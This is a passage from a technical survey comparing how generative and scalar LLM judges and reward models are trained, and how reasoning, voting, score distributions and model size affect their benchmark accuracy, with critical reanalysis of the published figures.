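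Whitehouse and colleagues also tried penalizing wrong verdicts and concluded that this made the judge marginally worse. That conclusion looks doubtful. If GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as it usually does, rewards of 1 and 0 produce the same adjusted values as rewards of 1 and −1. Yet the judge trained with the penalty scored 2.9 points higher on JudgeBench and 6.3 points lower on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that tests whether answers obey detailed constraints. Differences of that size between two nearly identical training runs are probably mostly noise, so reported gains of two or three points on small benchmarks may be noise too.

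To reduce position bias, the recipe puts both orders of each pair into the same training batch. A stricter version gives the reward only if the judge is right in both orders. This made the 8B judge more consistent but no more accurate. The share of PPE's correctness pairs that it got right in both orders rose from 39.1% to 43.9%, while its accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%.

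Whitehouse and colleagues then trained a pointwise judge on the same pairs. It scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and gets a reward when the better answer has the higher score. The order of the answers can't affect the scores, but the judge was no more accurate on these pairs than the pairwise judge. The pointwise judge was right on 53.8% of the pairs, and the pairwise judge was right in both orders on 39.1%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because random scores with no ties would be right 50% of the time, while random pairwise guesses would be right in both orders 25% of the time. If a tie counts as half a correct verdict, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, and the pairwise judge averages 58.8% over the two orders. At 70B the figures are 71.9% and 72.6%.

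Other training recipes from the same year differ mainly in what comes before reinforcement learning. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) first train the judge to imitate about 8,700 examples of reasoning from stronger models such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They prompt the judge to classify each task as reasoning or ordinary chat. For reasoning tasks, the judge solves the problem itself before looking for errors in the answers. For chat, it writes a weighted rubric and applies it.

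Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone is not enough, but it produced most of the improvement in their own test. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 85.8% on RewardBench before training and 89.5% after reinforcement learning. Adding the structured prompt raised the score to 90.8%, and adding the imitation stage raised it to 91.4%. Imitation may help more with stability, since the training reward dropped sharply near the end of a 14-billion-parameter run without it.

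*Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) skips the imitation stage by starting from Qwen models that had already learned to write long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. It uses far more data, about 420,000 pairs, some labeled by GPT-4o and others by programs that check the final answer. The judge accepts only two answers at a time, so larger sets go through a knockout tournament. Think-RM and Think-J, two more judges from 2025, also combine training on written reasoning with rewards for correct verdicts.

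Chen and colleagues trained a 14B judge with output limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens and found that accuracy rose with the limit. They changed the limit in training and testing together, so a developer can't infer from this result whether raising the limit would make an existing judge more accurate.

### Gains over judges trained on the same pairs

Most headline comparisons in these papers change several things at once. J1's 70B judge, for instance, outscored every scalar judge in its PPE comparison, but those judges were smaller and had different base models and training data. A fairer baseline is a scalar or direct judge trained from the same base model on the same pairs. The table lists such comparisons on RewardBench.

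| Reasoning or critique judge | Parameters | Baseline | Gain in points | What else differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankner and colleagues | 8B | Scalar | 4.65 | Critiques from a 405B model |
| Ankner and colleagues | 70B | Scalar | 5.84 | Critiques from a 405B model |
| Mahan and colleagues, trained on UltraFeedback | 8B | Direct | 3.0 | Majority of 32 samples; DPO |
| Chen and colleagues | 32B | Direct | 0.5 | Reasoning from stronger models; reinforcement learning |
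| *Reward Reasoning Model* | 7B | Direct | 2.0 | Nothing stated |
| *Reward Reasoning Model* | 32B | Direct | 0.8 | Nothing stated |

The gains over judges that score directly are small, and at 32B parameters they could be due to chance. A score of 91% on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs would have a standard error of about half a percentage point even if every pair counted equally.

Accuracy in individual categories changed more than the averages did, in both directions. In *Reward Reasoning Model*, reasoning raised the 7B judge's accuracy on math and code from 79.5% to 90.0% but lowered it on safety from 85.5% to 80.7%. At 32B, accuracy rose from 90.9% to 98.3% on math and code but fell from 85.1% to 81.1% on hard chat questions. This fits the idea that a chain of thought helps when a question requires working through steps. Results on safety are mixed, though, since Mahan and colleagues' reasoning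 judge had its biggest advantage there.

RewardBench may also understate the benefit of reasoning. Chen and colleagues' judge gained only half a point there, but 3.7 points on RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects subtle errors and ignores style, and 7.1 on RMB. As a control, they also trained a judge to imitate the stronger models' reasoning and then to give only verdicts. It averaged 77.8% over the three benchmarks, barely above the plain direct judge's 77.4% and well below the full recipe's 81.2%. Seeing good reasoning in training therefore wasn't enough unless the judge also reasoned when it judged.

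The RMB result calls for some caution because the benchmark's labels come from GPT-4 Turbo. Learning to reason like o3 or Claude may bring a judge closer to the preferences of language models in general, which would raise its measured accuracy on RMB. Most of the gain on RMB did appear after imitation alone. With only the roughly 9,000 imitation examples as training data, the reasoning judge scored 72.0% and a direct judge scored 66.9%.

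J1 doesn't include a scalar reward model or a judge that scores without reasoning, trained on the same data, as a baseline. Its closest comparison is with EvalPlanner, an earlier reasoning judge trained on the same pairs with DPO. At 70B, J1 scored 72.9% on PPE's correctness pairs and EvalPlanner scored 70.2%, but EvalPlanner was half a point ahead on RewardBench. Because both judges reason before scoring, these results compare training methods and don't show whether reasoning helps.

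Generative judges don't always outperform scalar judges trained on matched data. Whitehouse and colleagues reprint PPE results for two 27-billion-parameter judges from DeepSeek, each trained on 237,000 preference pairs. The scalar judge averaged 67.5%, and the generative judge, DeepSeek-GRM, averaged 62.2%.

### The same recipe at several sizes

J1 lets us compare a small judge trained to reason with a large model that is only prompted. The starting models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, so the larger one is also a slightly newer release.

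| Accuracy (%) | 8B, prompted | 8B, trained | 70B, prompted | 70B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 69.5 | 85.7 | 85.4 | 93.3 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 | 73.4 | 69.5 | 82.7 |
| JudgeBench, right in both orders | 32.3 | 42.0 | 48.6 | 60.0 |
| PPE, correctness | 54.7 | 59.2 | 65.7 | 72.9 |
| PPE, human votes | 56.4 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

The trained 8B judge matches the untrained 70B model on RewardBench and beats it on RM-Bench. But the untrained 70B model is more than six points better on JudgeBench and PPE's correctness pairs, where answer keys and programs decide which answer is right. Training can teach a small judge what a good answer usually looks like, but the judge may still be unable to solve the problem itself.

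Training also improved the 70B model by more points than the 8B model on JudgeBench and PPE's correctness pairs, but by fewer on RewardBench, partly because the 70B model had less room to improve there.

Training improved the 70B judge's agreement with human votes by only 0.4 points (last row). In Frick and colleagues' small experiment, that agreement was the best predictor of policy quality, but most of J1's improvement at 70B came on other measures.

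*Reward Reasoning Model* separates the effects of size and reasoning more cleanly, because it compares direct and reasoning judges at both 7B and 32B. Going from 7B to 32B raised RewardBench accuracy by 10.2 points for the direct judge and 9.0 for the reasoning judge. Adding reasoning raised it by 2.0 points at 7B and 0.8 at 32B. The direct 32B judge scored 90.4%, compared with 82.2% for the reasoning 7B judge.

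A larger judge can also use less compute than a smaller one that reasons. By the rule of thumb for compute, a direct 32B judge that reads 1,500 tokens uses as many operations as a 7B judge that reads the same text and writes about 5,400 tokens. A 7B judge that writes less than that uses less compute, but here it was also eight points less accurate than the 32B judge. On math and code alone, the reasoning 7B judge nearly matches the direct 32B judge, at 90.0% against 90.9%. How well reasoning makes up for smaller size therefore depends heavily on what the judge has to assess.

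Chen and colleagues report that their reasoning judges' average scores rose steadily with size, from 73.9% at 7B to 77.8% at 14B and 81.2% at 32B. The improvement over each starting model also grew with size, and they fitted a line to it and extended the line to 72B. Three points from one model family are weak evidence for what they call a scaling law. They contrast their results with those of scalar judges from the InternLM2 family, where the 20B model averaged 73.6% and the 7B model 73.9%.

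Zhang and colleagues tested verifiers that select math solutions, using Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters. Every type of verifier improved with size, including scalar ones, and the reasoning verifier was best at each size. Scalar judges can evidently benefit from size too, at least when the training data stays the same.

### What a high score can miss

Top scores on RewardBench are close to the maximum. Several judges from 2025 scored above 93%, and the 32B judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* reached 98.3% on math and code. At that level, it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects a better judge or chance. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep, which biases J1's score there slightly upward.

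A judge can also score high on one benchmark and low on another. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar judge, scored 93.8% on RewardBench in Chen and colleagues' comparison. On PPE's correctness pairs it scored 54.7%, and on the math pairs among them 46.2%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A newer version scored 94.3% on RewardBench, three points above the 32B reasoning judge in *Reward Reasoning Model*. But when both judges had to pick the best of 32 answers, the scalar judge picked a correct one 55.8% of the time and the reasoning judge 77.4%. Some of that gap surely comes from the base models, since the reasoning judge started from a model that was already strong at math.

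Noisy labels can also make it hard to tell whether reasoning helps. On PPE's human votes, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B scored 65.9%, GPT-4o 67.1%, DeepSeek-R1 68.0% and a 27B scalar judge 68.3%. These judges differ greatly in size and method, yet their scores are within 2.4 points of each other. Reasoning may not help predict what users like, or these judges may already be near the highest score that the noisy votes allow.

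A correct verdict also doesn't mean that the reasoning behind it was sound. Chen and colleagues illustrate their judge with a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. The judge gives accuracy the most weight and prefers the right answer, in part because the other one lists vision loss, which the judge calls untypical. But vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, which can block blood vessels in the eye and damage the retina. A reward for the verdict alone would reinforce this mistake along with the rest of the critique.

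*EnGRICH* (2026) describes one way to measure this. GPT-5.5 turns a person's written feedback on a pair of answers into a checklist of three to seven points. It then extracts the claims from a judge's critique and matches them to the checklist, with each claim matching at most one point. The score is

F1 = 2M / (a + h)

where M is the total strength of the matches, a is the number of claims in the critique and h is the number of points on the checklist. If a critique makes four claims and three of them fully match a checklist of five points, the score is 6/9, or 0.67. Padding the critique with irrelevant claims lowers the score, because a grows and M doesn't. The method still depends on a language model to do the matching, and it would penalise a judge for noticing a real flaw that the person missed.

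Even with better labels and critique scores, a benchmark would still test judges on a fixed set of answers. If a judge overrates a style of answer that is rare in the benchmark, its accuracy will barely fall, but a policy trained on its scores could learn to produce that style often.

### Where scalar and generative judges stand

Scalar and generative judges led on different benchmarks in the 2025 comparisons. The table shows the highest score for each kind of judge from Whitehouse and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, excluding results that used repeated sampling. The judges differ in size, data and base model, so the table compares finished models rather than the methods used to build them.

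| Benchmark | Best scalar judge | Best generative judge |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, 95.1% | EvalPlanner-Llama-70B, 93.8% |
| RM-Bench | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, 70.9% | DeepSeek-R1, 88.6% |
| RMB | INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, 70.5% | GPT-4o, 73.8% |
| PPE, human votes | DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, 68.3% | DeepSeek-R1, 68.0% |
| PPE, correctness | DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, 66.7% | DeepSeek-R1, 76.5% |

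Generative judges lead most clearly on RM-Bench and PPE's correctness pairs, where a judge scores well by finding errors. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters in total and no special training as a judge, so much of its lead probably comes from general problem-solving ability. Chen and colleagues' 32B judge came fairly close to it on RM-Bench, with 83.9%.

RewardBench 2 was meant to restore some room for scores to improve, and Malik and colleagues found that judges scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. They also collected new prompts from people, whereas most other benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers run on the policies. The 8B scalar judge beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 on RewardBench 2, but both are general models from 2025 with no special training as judges, so the result is weak evidence about how good the best generative judges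 of 2026 are.

Newer scores on RewardBench 2 aren't always comparable with the 2025 ones, because researchers adapt the test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), a study of written guidance for judges, drops the "ties" questions and sets aside 500 others for developing the guidance, leaving 1,263 of the original 1,865. The judge sees all four answers in one prompt, in shuffled order, and picks the best. The reported accuracy is an average over three runs. A scalar judge scores each answer without seeing the others, so the two kinds of judge would be doing different tasks even on the same questions.

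## Voting experiments: many judgments from one model against a larger model

Developers of reasoning judges in 2025 mostly tried to make each judgment as accurate as possible. Liu and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek wanted a judge that also becomes more accurate when it judges the same answers many times. They built DeepSeek-GRM-27B from Google's open model Gemma-2-27B, and they claim that sampling it repeatedly can improve accuracy more than training a larger model.

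### Principles, critiques and scores

The judge reads a prompt with one or more answers. Its instructions list four general criteria, such as usefulness and relevance, and the judge adds its own criteria for the task, each with a weight. Liu and colleagues call these principles. For one coding problem, the judge gave 40% of the weight to computing the right numbers, 30% to readable code, 20% to edge cases and 10% to efficiency. The judge then critiques the answers using these principles and gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

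Good principles help, but models don't reliably write them. On RewardBench's hard chat questions, the original Gemma-2-27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with its own, and 68.0% with a filtered set from GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 76.1% without principles, 75.9% with its own unfiltered ones, and 77.8% with the filtered set. The filter used the test's labels, keeping only principles that had led GPT-4o to the labelled answer. Some of the gain from filtering may therefore be leakage.

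Training has two stages. In the first, rejective fine-tuning, the model imitates judgments that passed a filter. DeepSeek-V2.5, a larger model, judged each training item three times. Liu and colleagues discarded judgments that disagreed with the label, and dropped items that were too easy because all three judgments were right. The larger model rarely got the verdict right on some items, so they also used hinted sampling, which puts the number of the best answer in the prompt and asks for one more judgment. With the hint, the larger model had less need to find the reason for the verdict, and it took shortcuts in some critiques, especially on reasoning tasks. The training set contained about 186,000 judgments and 1.07 million general instruction examples.

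The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on 237,000 items, with four judgments per item. A judgment earns a reward of 1 if it scores the best answer strictly above every other, and −1 otherwise. Ties earn −1, which pushes the judge to separate the answers. When there is only one answer to judge, the judge must output its label, 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, to earn the reward of 1. The reward does not depend on the quality of the principles or the critique. Liu and colleagues needed a fairly strong penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because with a weaker one the judge tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, such as RMB's harmlessness questions.

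The finished judge averaged 69.9% across RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB. It averaged 67.5% when it didn't write principles, and 68.8% after the imitation stage alone. Reinforcement learning without any of the filtered judgments reached 68.7%, so the judge learns much of the same thing in both stages.

### Summing the scores

To combine k judgments, Liu and colleagues add up the scores that each answer received:

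total for answer i = S(i,1) + S(i,2) + … + S(i,k)

Here S(i,j) is the score of answer i in judgment j. Suppose the judge scores the two answers to the train question four times.

| Judgment | A: "16:15" (correct) | B: greeting, then "16:05" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 28 |

The first judgment is a tie, and the next two slightly favour B. In the fourth, the judge works out that 95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes and marks B down heavily. B would win a majority vote by two to one, but A has the higher total because summing counts the size of each difference.

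Summing also makes the scale finer. A single score can take 10 values, the total of four scores can take 37 (from 4 to 40), and the total of 32 can take 289. Two answers that both deserve roughly an 8 will often tie on a single judgment but rarely on a total. Liu and colleagues break ties at random.

However, one poor judgment with an extreme score can outweigh several good ones. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues trained a filter they call a meta reward model. This scalar model, also built from Gemma-2-27B, takes the prompt, the answers and one judgment, and predicts whether the judgment ranks the right answer first. By default, they keep the half of the judgments that the filter rates highest and sum only those scores.

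They illustrate the process with two programs for a number sequence, one of which adds an extra term by mistake. In three judgments, the faulty program got 8, 5 and 7, and the correct one got 8, 9 and 10, for totals of 20 and 27. The first judgment, which gave both programs 8, included a claim that both had an error. The filter scored that judgment −15.8 and the other two 1.3 and 1.7.

By the rule of thumb for compute, filtering roughly doubles the amount needed for each judgment, because the filter is as large as the judge and has to process all of the judge's input and output.

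### How much voting added

The table shows the 27B judge's accuracy on each benchmark. "Greedy" means the judge always writes the most likely next word, so it gives the same judgment every time. In the other rows, it samples its words with some randomness.

| Accuracy (%) | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
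| 1 sample | 85.2 | 62.4 | 59.5 | 64.4 | 67.9 |
| 8 samples | 87.7 | 64.9 | 60.3 | 69.5 | 70.6 |
| 32 samples | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.7 | 71.0 |
| 8 samples, filtered | 89.8 | 66.4 | 63.0 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| 32 samples, filtered | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

Liu and colleagues report that voting over 32 samples gains 3.1 points over a single random sample. A single greedy judgment already scores 69.9%, and 32 votes add 1.1 points to that, more than half of which comes from RewardBench. The rest of the 3.1 points only makes up for accuracy lost to random sampling. Going from 8 samples to 32 quadruples the computation and adds 0.4 points.

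Filtering helped more than adding votes, with eight filtered samples beating 32 unfiltered ones by a point at roughly half the compute. But the filter uses a second trained model, so this gain doesn't come from voting alone.

Voting helped more when the judge scored answers one at a time. Liu and colleagues tested this on ReaLMistake, a set of single answers that may contain errors, by measuring ROC-AUC, the chance that a sound answer outscores a flawed one. It rose from 72.2% with greedy decoding to 74.4% with eight votes, about the same as GPT-4o's 74.3%. A ten-point scale leaves many answers tied, and voting may have helped here because adding up the votes gives finer scores.

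Liu and colleagues also sampled other judges eight times, all built from the same base model and trained on compatible data. One of these, LLM-as-a-Judge, picks the better answer instead of scoring both. It went through the same two training stages as DeepSeek-GRM, with only pairs in the second, so it is not an untrained baseline.

| Judge (average accuracy, %) | Greedy | 1 sample | 8 samples | Gain over 1 sample | Gain over greedy |
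|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the better answer, majority vote | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Same, votes weighted by probability | 67.8 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Critique-out-Loud | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, imitation stage only | 68.8 | 67.8 | 69.3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-GRM | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

Critique-out-Loud gained little from averaging eight scores because its scoring layer gives nearly the same number even when the critique changes a lot. For the same reason, it lost almost nothing when it switched from greedy decoding to a single random sample. DeepSeek-GRM's gain over a single sample was larger partly because it lost more in that switch. All the gains are below one point when measured from greedy decoding.

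### Thirty-two votes against 671 billion parameters

To compare voting with model size, Liu and colleagues trained judges from larger DeepSeek models and tested them on RewardBench. The 27B judge scored 88.5% with 32 votes, and a 671B judge built from DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.4% with one greedy judgment. A 236B judge scored 85.3%, below the 27B judge's greedy score of 86.0%. Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that adding inference compute can help more than increasing model size.

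However, the larger judges were not trained the same way. They had no reinforcement learning and were trained on only 50,000 filtered judgments, because Liu and colleagues lacked the resources for more. At 27B, reinforcement learning had raised the RewardBench score from 84.5% to 86.0%. If it had helped the 671B judge by a similar amount, that judge would have been ahead again without voting. The models also come from different families, and voting was not used with the larger ones.

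Compute wasn't matched either. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, only 1.4 times as many as the 27B Gemma model uses. If both judges write equally long critiques, 32 judgments by the 27B model take about 23 times as many operations as one by the 671B model. With 1,500 tokens of input and 500 of output per judgment, this would fall to about seven times if the 27B model processed the input once for each of the two answer orders and reused the result. A developer could therefore use the same compute to take a vote over several judgments from the 671B model.

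The small judge needs far less memory, and its votes can run in parallel, so eight of them take little more time than one. Training it also takes less compute, about 35 hours on 128 A100 processors for both stages. A developer who can't host a 671B model may reasonably prefer 32 votes from a 27B one, but these results don't show that voting uses compute more efficiently.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes much longer chains of thought, scored 84.9% without special training as a judge. This was 0.4 points below the 236B judge, and Liu and colleagues conclude that long reasoning does little for general-purpose judging. But they tested R1 on only 300 items because of the cost, so the standard error is about two points and the gap is too small to be meaningful. R1's results by category are more informative. It scored 95.6% on math and code, nine points more than the 671B judge, but 73.3%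 on safety, where the 671B judge scored 88.3%.

### Where scalar judges still led

Even with voting, the generative judge scored lower on PPE's correctness pairs than a scalar judge that Liu and colleagues trained from the same base model on the same preference data.

| Accuracy (%) | Scalar | DeepSeek-GRM, greedy | 32 votes | 32 votes, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 68.8 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 68.1 |
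| Math (MATH) | 73.2 | 68.8 | 69.4 | 70.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56.8 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| Code (MBPP-Plus) | 68.8 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.8 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.0 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| Average | 66.7 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 63.2 |

Voting helps least in the code row, where the generative judge does no better than chance and 32 votes don't improve its accuracy. The scalar judge gets more than two thirds of the same pairs right, so the programs contain a usable signal. Liu and colleagues suggest that scalar models pick up hidden features of an answer, while a generative judge has to reason well enough to find the error. When they gave DeepSeek-GRM the correct solution to compare against, its average over the five rows rose to 91.6%.

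The scalar judge was weak on RMB's harmlessness pairs, scoring 51.0% against DeepSeek-GRM's 76.1%. The filter is also a scalar model, and it seems to pass on some of this weakness along with some of the scalar judge's strength on correctness. When the filter kept 16 of the 32 judgments, DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2% on PPE's correctness pairs and 70.3% on RMB. When it kept only the best-rated judgment, DeepSeek-GRM scored 65.2% on both. The fewer judgments the filter keeps, the more its ratings determine the verdict, and the closer the results get to the scalar judge's 66.7% on PPE's correctness pairs and 57.9% on RMB.

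The scalar judge's overall performance is not entirely clear. Liu and colleagues report that it scored 81.7% on RewardBench and 68.6% on average. But its scores in the four RewardBench categories average 87.1%, which is the total reported for a second scalar judge that compares pairs. The second judge's category scores average 81.7%, so either the totals or the category rows appear to be swapped. If the totals were swapped, the first judge's overall average rises to 70.0%, level with greedy DeepSeek-GRM.

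Liu and colleagues also sampled ten wrong judgments from each benchmark and sorted them by cause. The judge usually chose sensible principles but failed to apply them, because the answer was too complex or because judging it required exact counting or expert knowledge, which more votes won't supply.

A few of the judge's apparent errors may be mistakes in the benchmark's labels. In one case, a user complained that a chatbot's cryptocurrency prices were wrong. In one answer the chatbot admitted that it had no live data, and in the other it listed new "real-time" prices. The judge preferred the honest answer by 7 votes to 5. This counted as a mistake on the benchmark, although nothing in the conversation suggests that the chatbot could look prices up.

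### Using the whole distribution of scores

If a judge doesn't reason first, its average score can be computed without sampling, because the model assigns a probability to every possible score before writing one. Suppose it gives answer A a 7, 8 or 9 with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and answer B the same scores with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Greedy decoding gives both an 8. The probability-weighted means are 8.2 and 7.8, so A wins. Summing an unlimited number of sampled scores would also favor A, but computing the means takes only one pass.

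*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean of the judgment distribution with the most likely verdict for GPT-4o and three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the models scored each response separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning, using the mean raised RewardBench accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the same benchmark, 32 votes raised DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy by 2.5 points over greedy decoding.

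Ties explain nearly all of the gain from using the mean. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean picked the better answer 72% of the time. Since a tie counts as half a correct verdict, using the mean adds 22 points on those pairs, which accounts for 3.7 of the 4 points gained overall. For Llama, which tied on 35% of pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. Asking for a score from 1 to 99 didn't help greedy decoding, and GPT-4o's greedy scores tied slightly more often on that scale. The probabilities contained information that was missing from the score the model wrote.

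Using a judge's probabilities also helps with position bias. Wang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B reason and then judge whether the first answer was better, worse or equal, with the answers shown in both orders. Combining the two verdicts gave 56.7% on RewardBench, because contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. Adding the probabilities from both orders before picking a verdict gave 73.1%. When the two verdicts conflicted, the correct one usually had the higher probability.

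A written chain of thought removes most of this information. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for a single answer averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it. Once the judge has written a critique, it puts nearly all its probability on the score the critique implies. The remaining uncertainty is about which critique it would write, and measuring that requires sampling several. Wang and colleagues didn't test sampling several critiques, so their results don't show whether the mean of one direct judgment beats a vote over many reasoned ones.

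Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, combined the two approaches. Their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares two attempts by an AI agent at a task on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of jobs done by typing commands into a computer. The instructions ask it to analyze both attempts before scoring them on a 20-point scale. The score for an attempt is

R = average over C criteria and K repetitions of [Σ p(score) × value of score]

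With whole-number scores, the judge tied on 27% of comparisons. Using all 20 score probabilities instead of only the most likely score raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.5%. Repeating each judgment 16 times instead of making it once raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.4%. Averaging judgments on three separate criteria gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for each criterion alone. Unlike repeating the same question, using separate criteria makes the judge look for different kinds of error. The tests used 200 sampled attempts, so the differences between the three methods are probably too small to rank them.

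These methods need the model's probabilities, which many developers of frontier models don't provide. Kwok and colleagues describe a two-stage workaround for such models. *Diffusion Reward Models* describes reward models that draw scores at random from a learned distribution without writing text, and more draws made their estimates more stable. The usual rule that reward models without text can't benefit from repeated sampling therefore applies only to those that return a fixed number.

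### Where the gains stop

In other studies too, the gains from voting often stopped after a handful of votes. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter direct judge and sampled it up to nine times. *VL-RewardBench* (2024) tested up to nine votes on answers about images, and *VideoRewardBench* (2025) tested up to 21 on answers about video.

| Judge and test | Votes | Accuracy (%) |
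|---|---|---|
| Direct 8B judge, RewardBench hard chat | 1, 5, 9 | 67.2, 67.4, 67.6 |
| Direct 8B judge, RewardBench 2 precise instructions | 1, 5, 9 | 35.9, 41.6, 41.3 |
| Direct 8B judge, RewardBench 2 focus | 1, 5, 9 | 85.2, 86.6, 86.5 |
| GPT-4o, *VL-RewardBench* | 1, 7 | 60.3, 62.7 |

*Judging in Latent Space* attributes the flat result on hard chat to the direct judge's lack of a written critique, which leaves no alternative lines of reasoning to sample. This can't fully explain the result, because the same judge gained more than five points on precise instructions. A judge that wrote out its evaluation gained only 0.7 points on hard chat from five votes, though it started higher, at 69.8%.

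In *VL-RewardBench*, some models got worse with more votes. Between one vote and five, Qwen2-VL-72B lost 1.7 points and Molmo-72B lost 2.6. *VideoRewardBench* attributes this to the sampling temperature of 0.2, which allowed very little randomness, and finds that voting helps most generative judges at a temperature of 1.0. The low temperature would explain why voting didn't help, since the votes would be nearly identical, but it explains an actual loss less well. Under the majority-vote formula, a judge that is usually wrong on many items would lose accuracy from voting at any temperature.

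At the higher temperature, a 7-billion-parameter general model and R1-Reward, a judge trained to reason, performed differently on a single attempt but converged on a similar ceiling by 21 votes. Much of the initial difference was apparently noise.

*LLMAdBench* (2026) tested a panel of different models instead of repeated votes from one. The models predicted people's preferences about advertising in chatbot answers by choosing between two versions or calling a tie. Eight models voting together scored 47.9% when the adverts were labelled and 50.4% when they weren't. The best single models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, scored 48.1% and 50.3%. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on such preferences beat the panel, with 50.5% and 55.8%. The eight models apparently made similar errors about what these people preferred, and the small judge was trained on data that they lacked.

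Weighting the judges can help where a simple majority vote doesn't. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to decide how much weight to give each judge's full score distribution on each item. Across 16 combinations of judges and datasets, the weighted scores' rank correlation with the reference scores was on average 0.039 higher than the best single judge's, and it was higher in 12 of the 16.

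*VoirDire* (2026) reports larger gains. It calibrates judges before combining them, and going from two judges to 20 raised accuracy by 5.5 to 10.1 points on six tasks with yes-or-no or preference labels. But the two-judge panels were drawn at random, while the full panel always included the best judge, so part of the gain probably comes from better judges rather than more judges. On one of six tasks with numerical scores, a set of paper reviews, the full panel made larger errors than a panel of two.

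Nearly all these experiments measure accuracy on fixed answers. *RRC* (2026) instead used votes from 3-billion-parameter judges as the reward for training a policy. Accuracy rose with every increase in the number of votes, though by less each time, which suggests that at least some of the benefit carries over to training. But the extra computation is harder to accommodate during training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that generative judges are far slower than scalar judges of the same size, which limits their use in large training runs. If a judge scores each answer separately, sampling 16 answers per prompt with eight votes per answer requires 128 written judgments per prompt.

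## Matched comparisons: the same judge with and without reasoning

Writing a chain of thought takes more compute for every judgment, as voting does, so a developer needs to know how much accuracy the reasoning itself adds. The benchmark papers allow only a rough estimate, because their reasoning judges and baselines were trained separately, often on different data. Hybrid models, such as those in Alibaba's open Qwen3 family, allow a cleaner test because they have a setting that turns lengthy reasoning on or off. The same parameters can then judge the same answers in both modes.

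Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, ran this comparison on Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. None of the models was specifically trained to judge, so the experiment also tests whether skills learned from solving problems carry over to judging.

Even here, the two modes differ in more than whether the model reasons. The prompt for the non-reasoning mode requires "a short explanation" before the verdict, so the comparison is between a brief critique and a long chain of thought. A judge that outputs only the verdict might do worse than either. A hybrid model also learns its two modes from different training examples, so one mode may be better trained. Both modes sample at a temperature of 0.6, and the accuracy lost to random sampling may differ between them.

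### Accuracy and tokens at three sizes

The table shows the overall results on the data Zhang and colleagues used to evaluate their router, described below. The last two columns give the share of the non-reasoning judge's errors that reasoning removed, after subtracting any new errors, and the ratio of tokens the judge wrote with reasoning to tokens it wrote without.

| Qwen3 model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Gain in points | Errors removed | Tokens |
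|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 | 28% | about 19 times |
| 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 | 25% | about 6.3 times |
| 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 | 32% | about 6.4 times |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps less as the model grows, because a larger judge is already more accurate without it. The gain did shrink from 1.7B to 4B, but the 8B model gained more than the 4B one. As a share of errors, the benefit was roughly constant across the three sizes. Three sizes from one family can't establish a trend in either direction.

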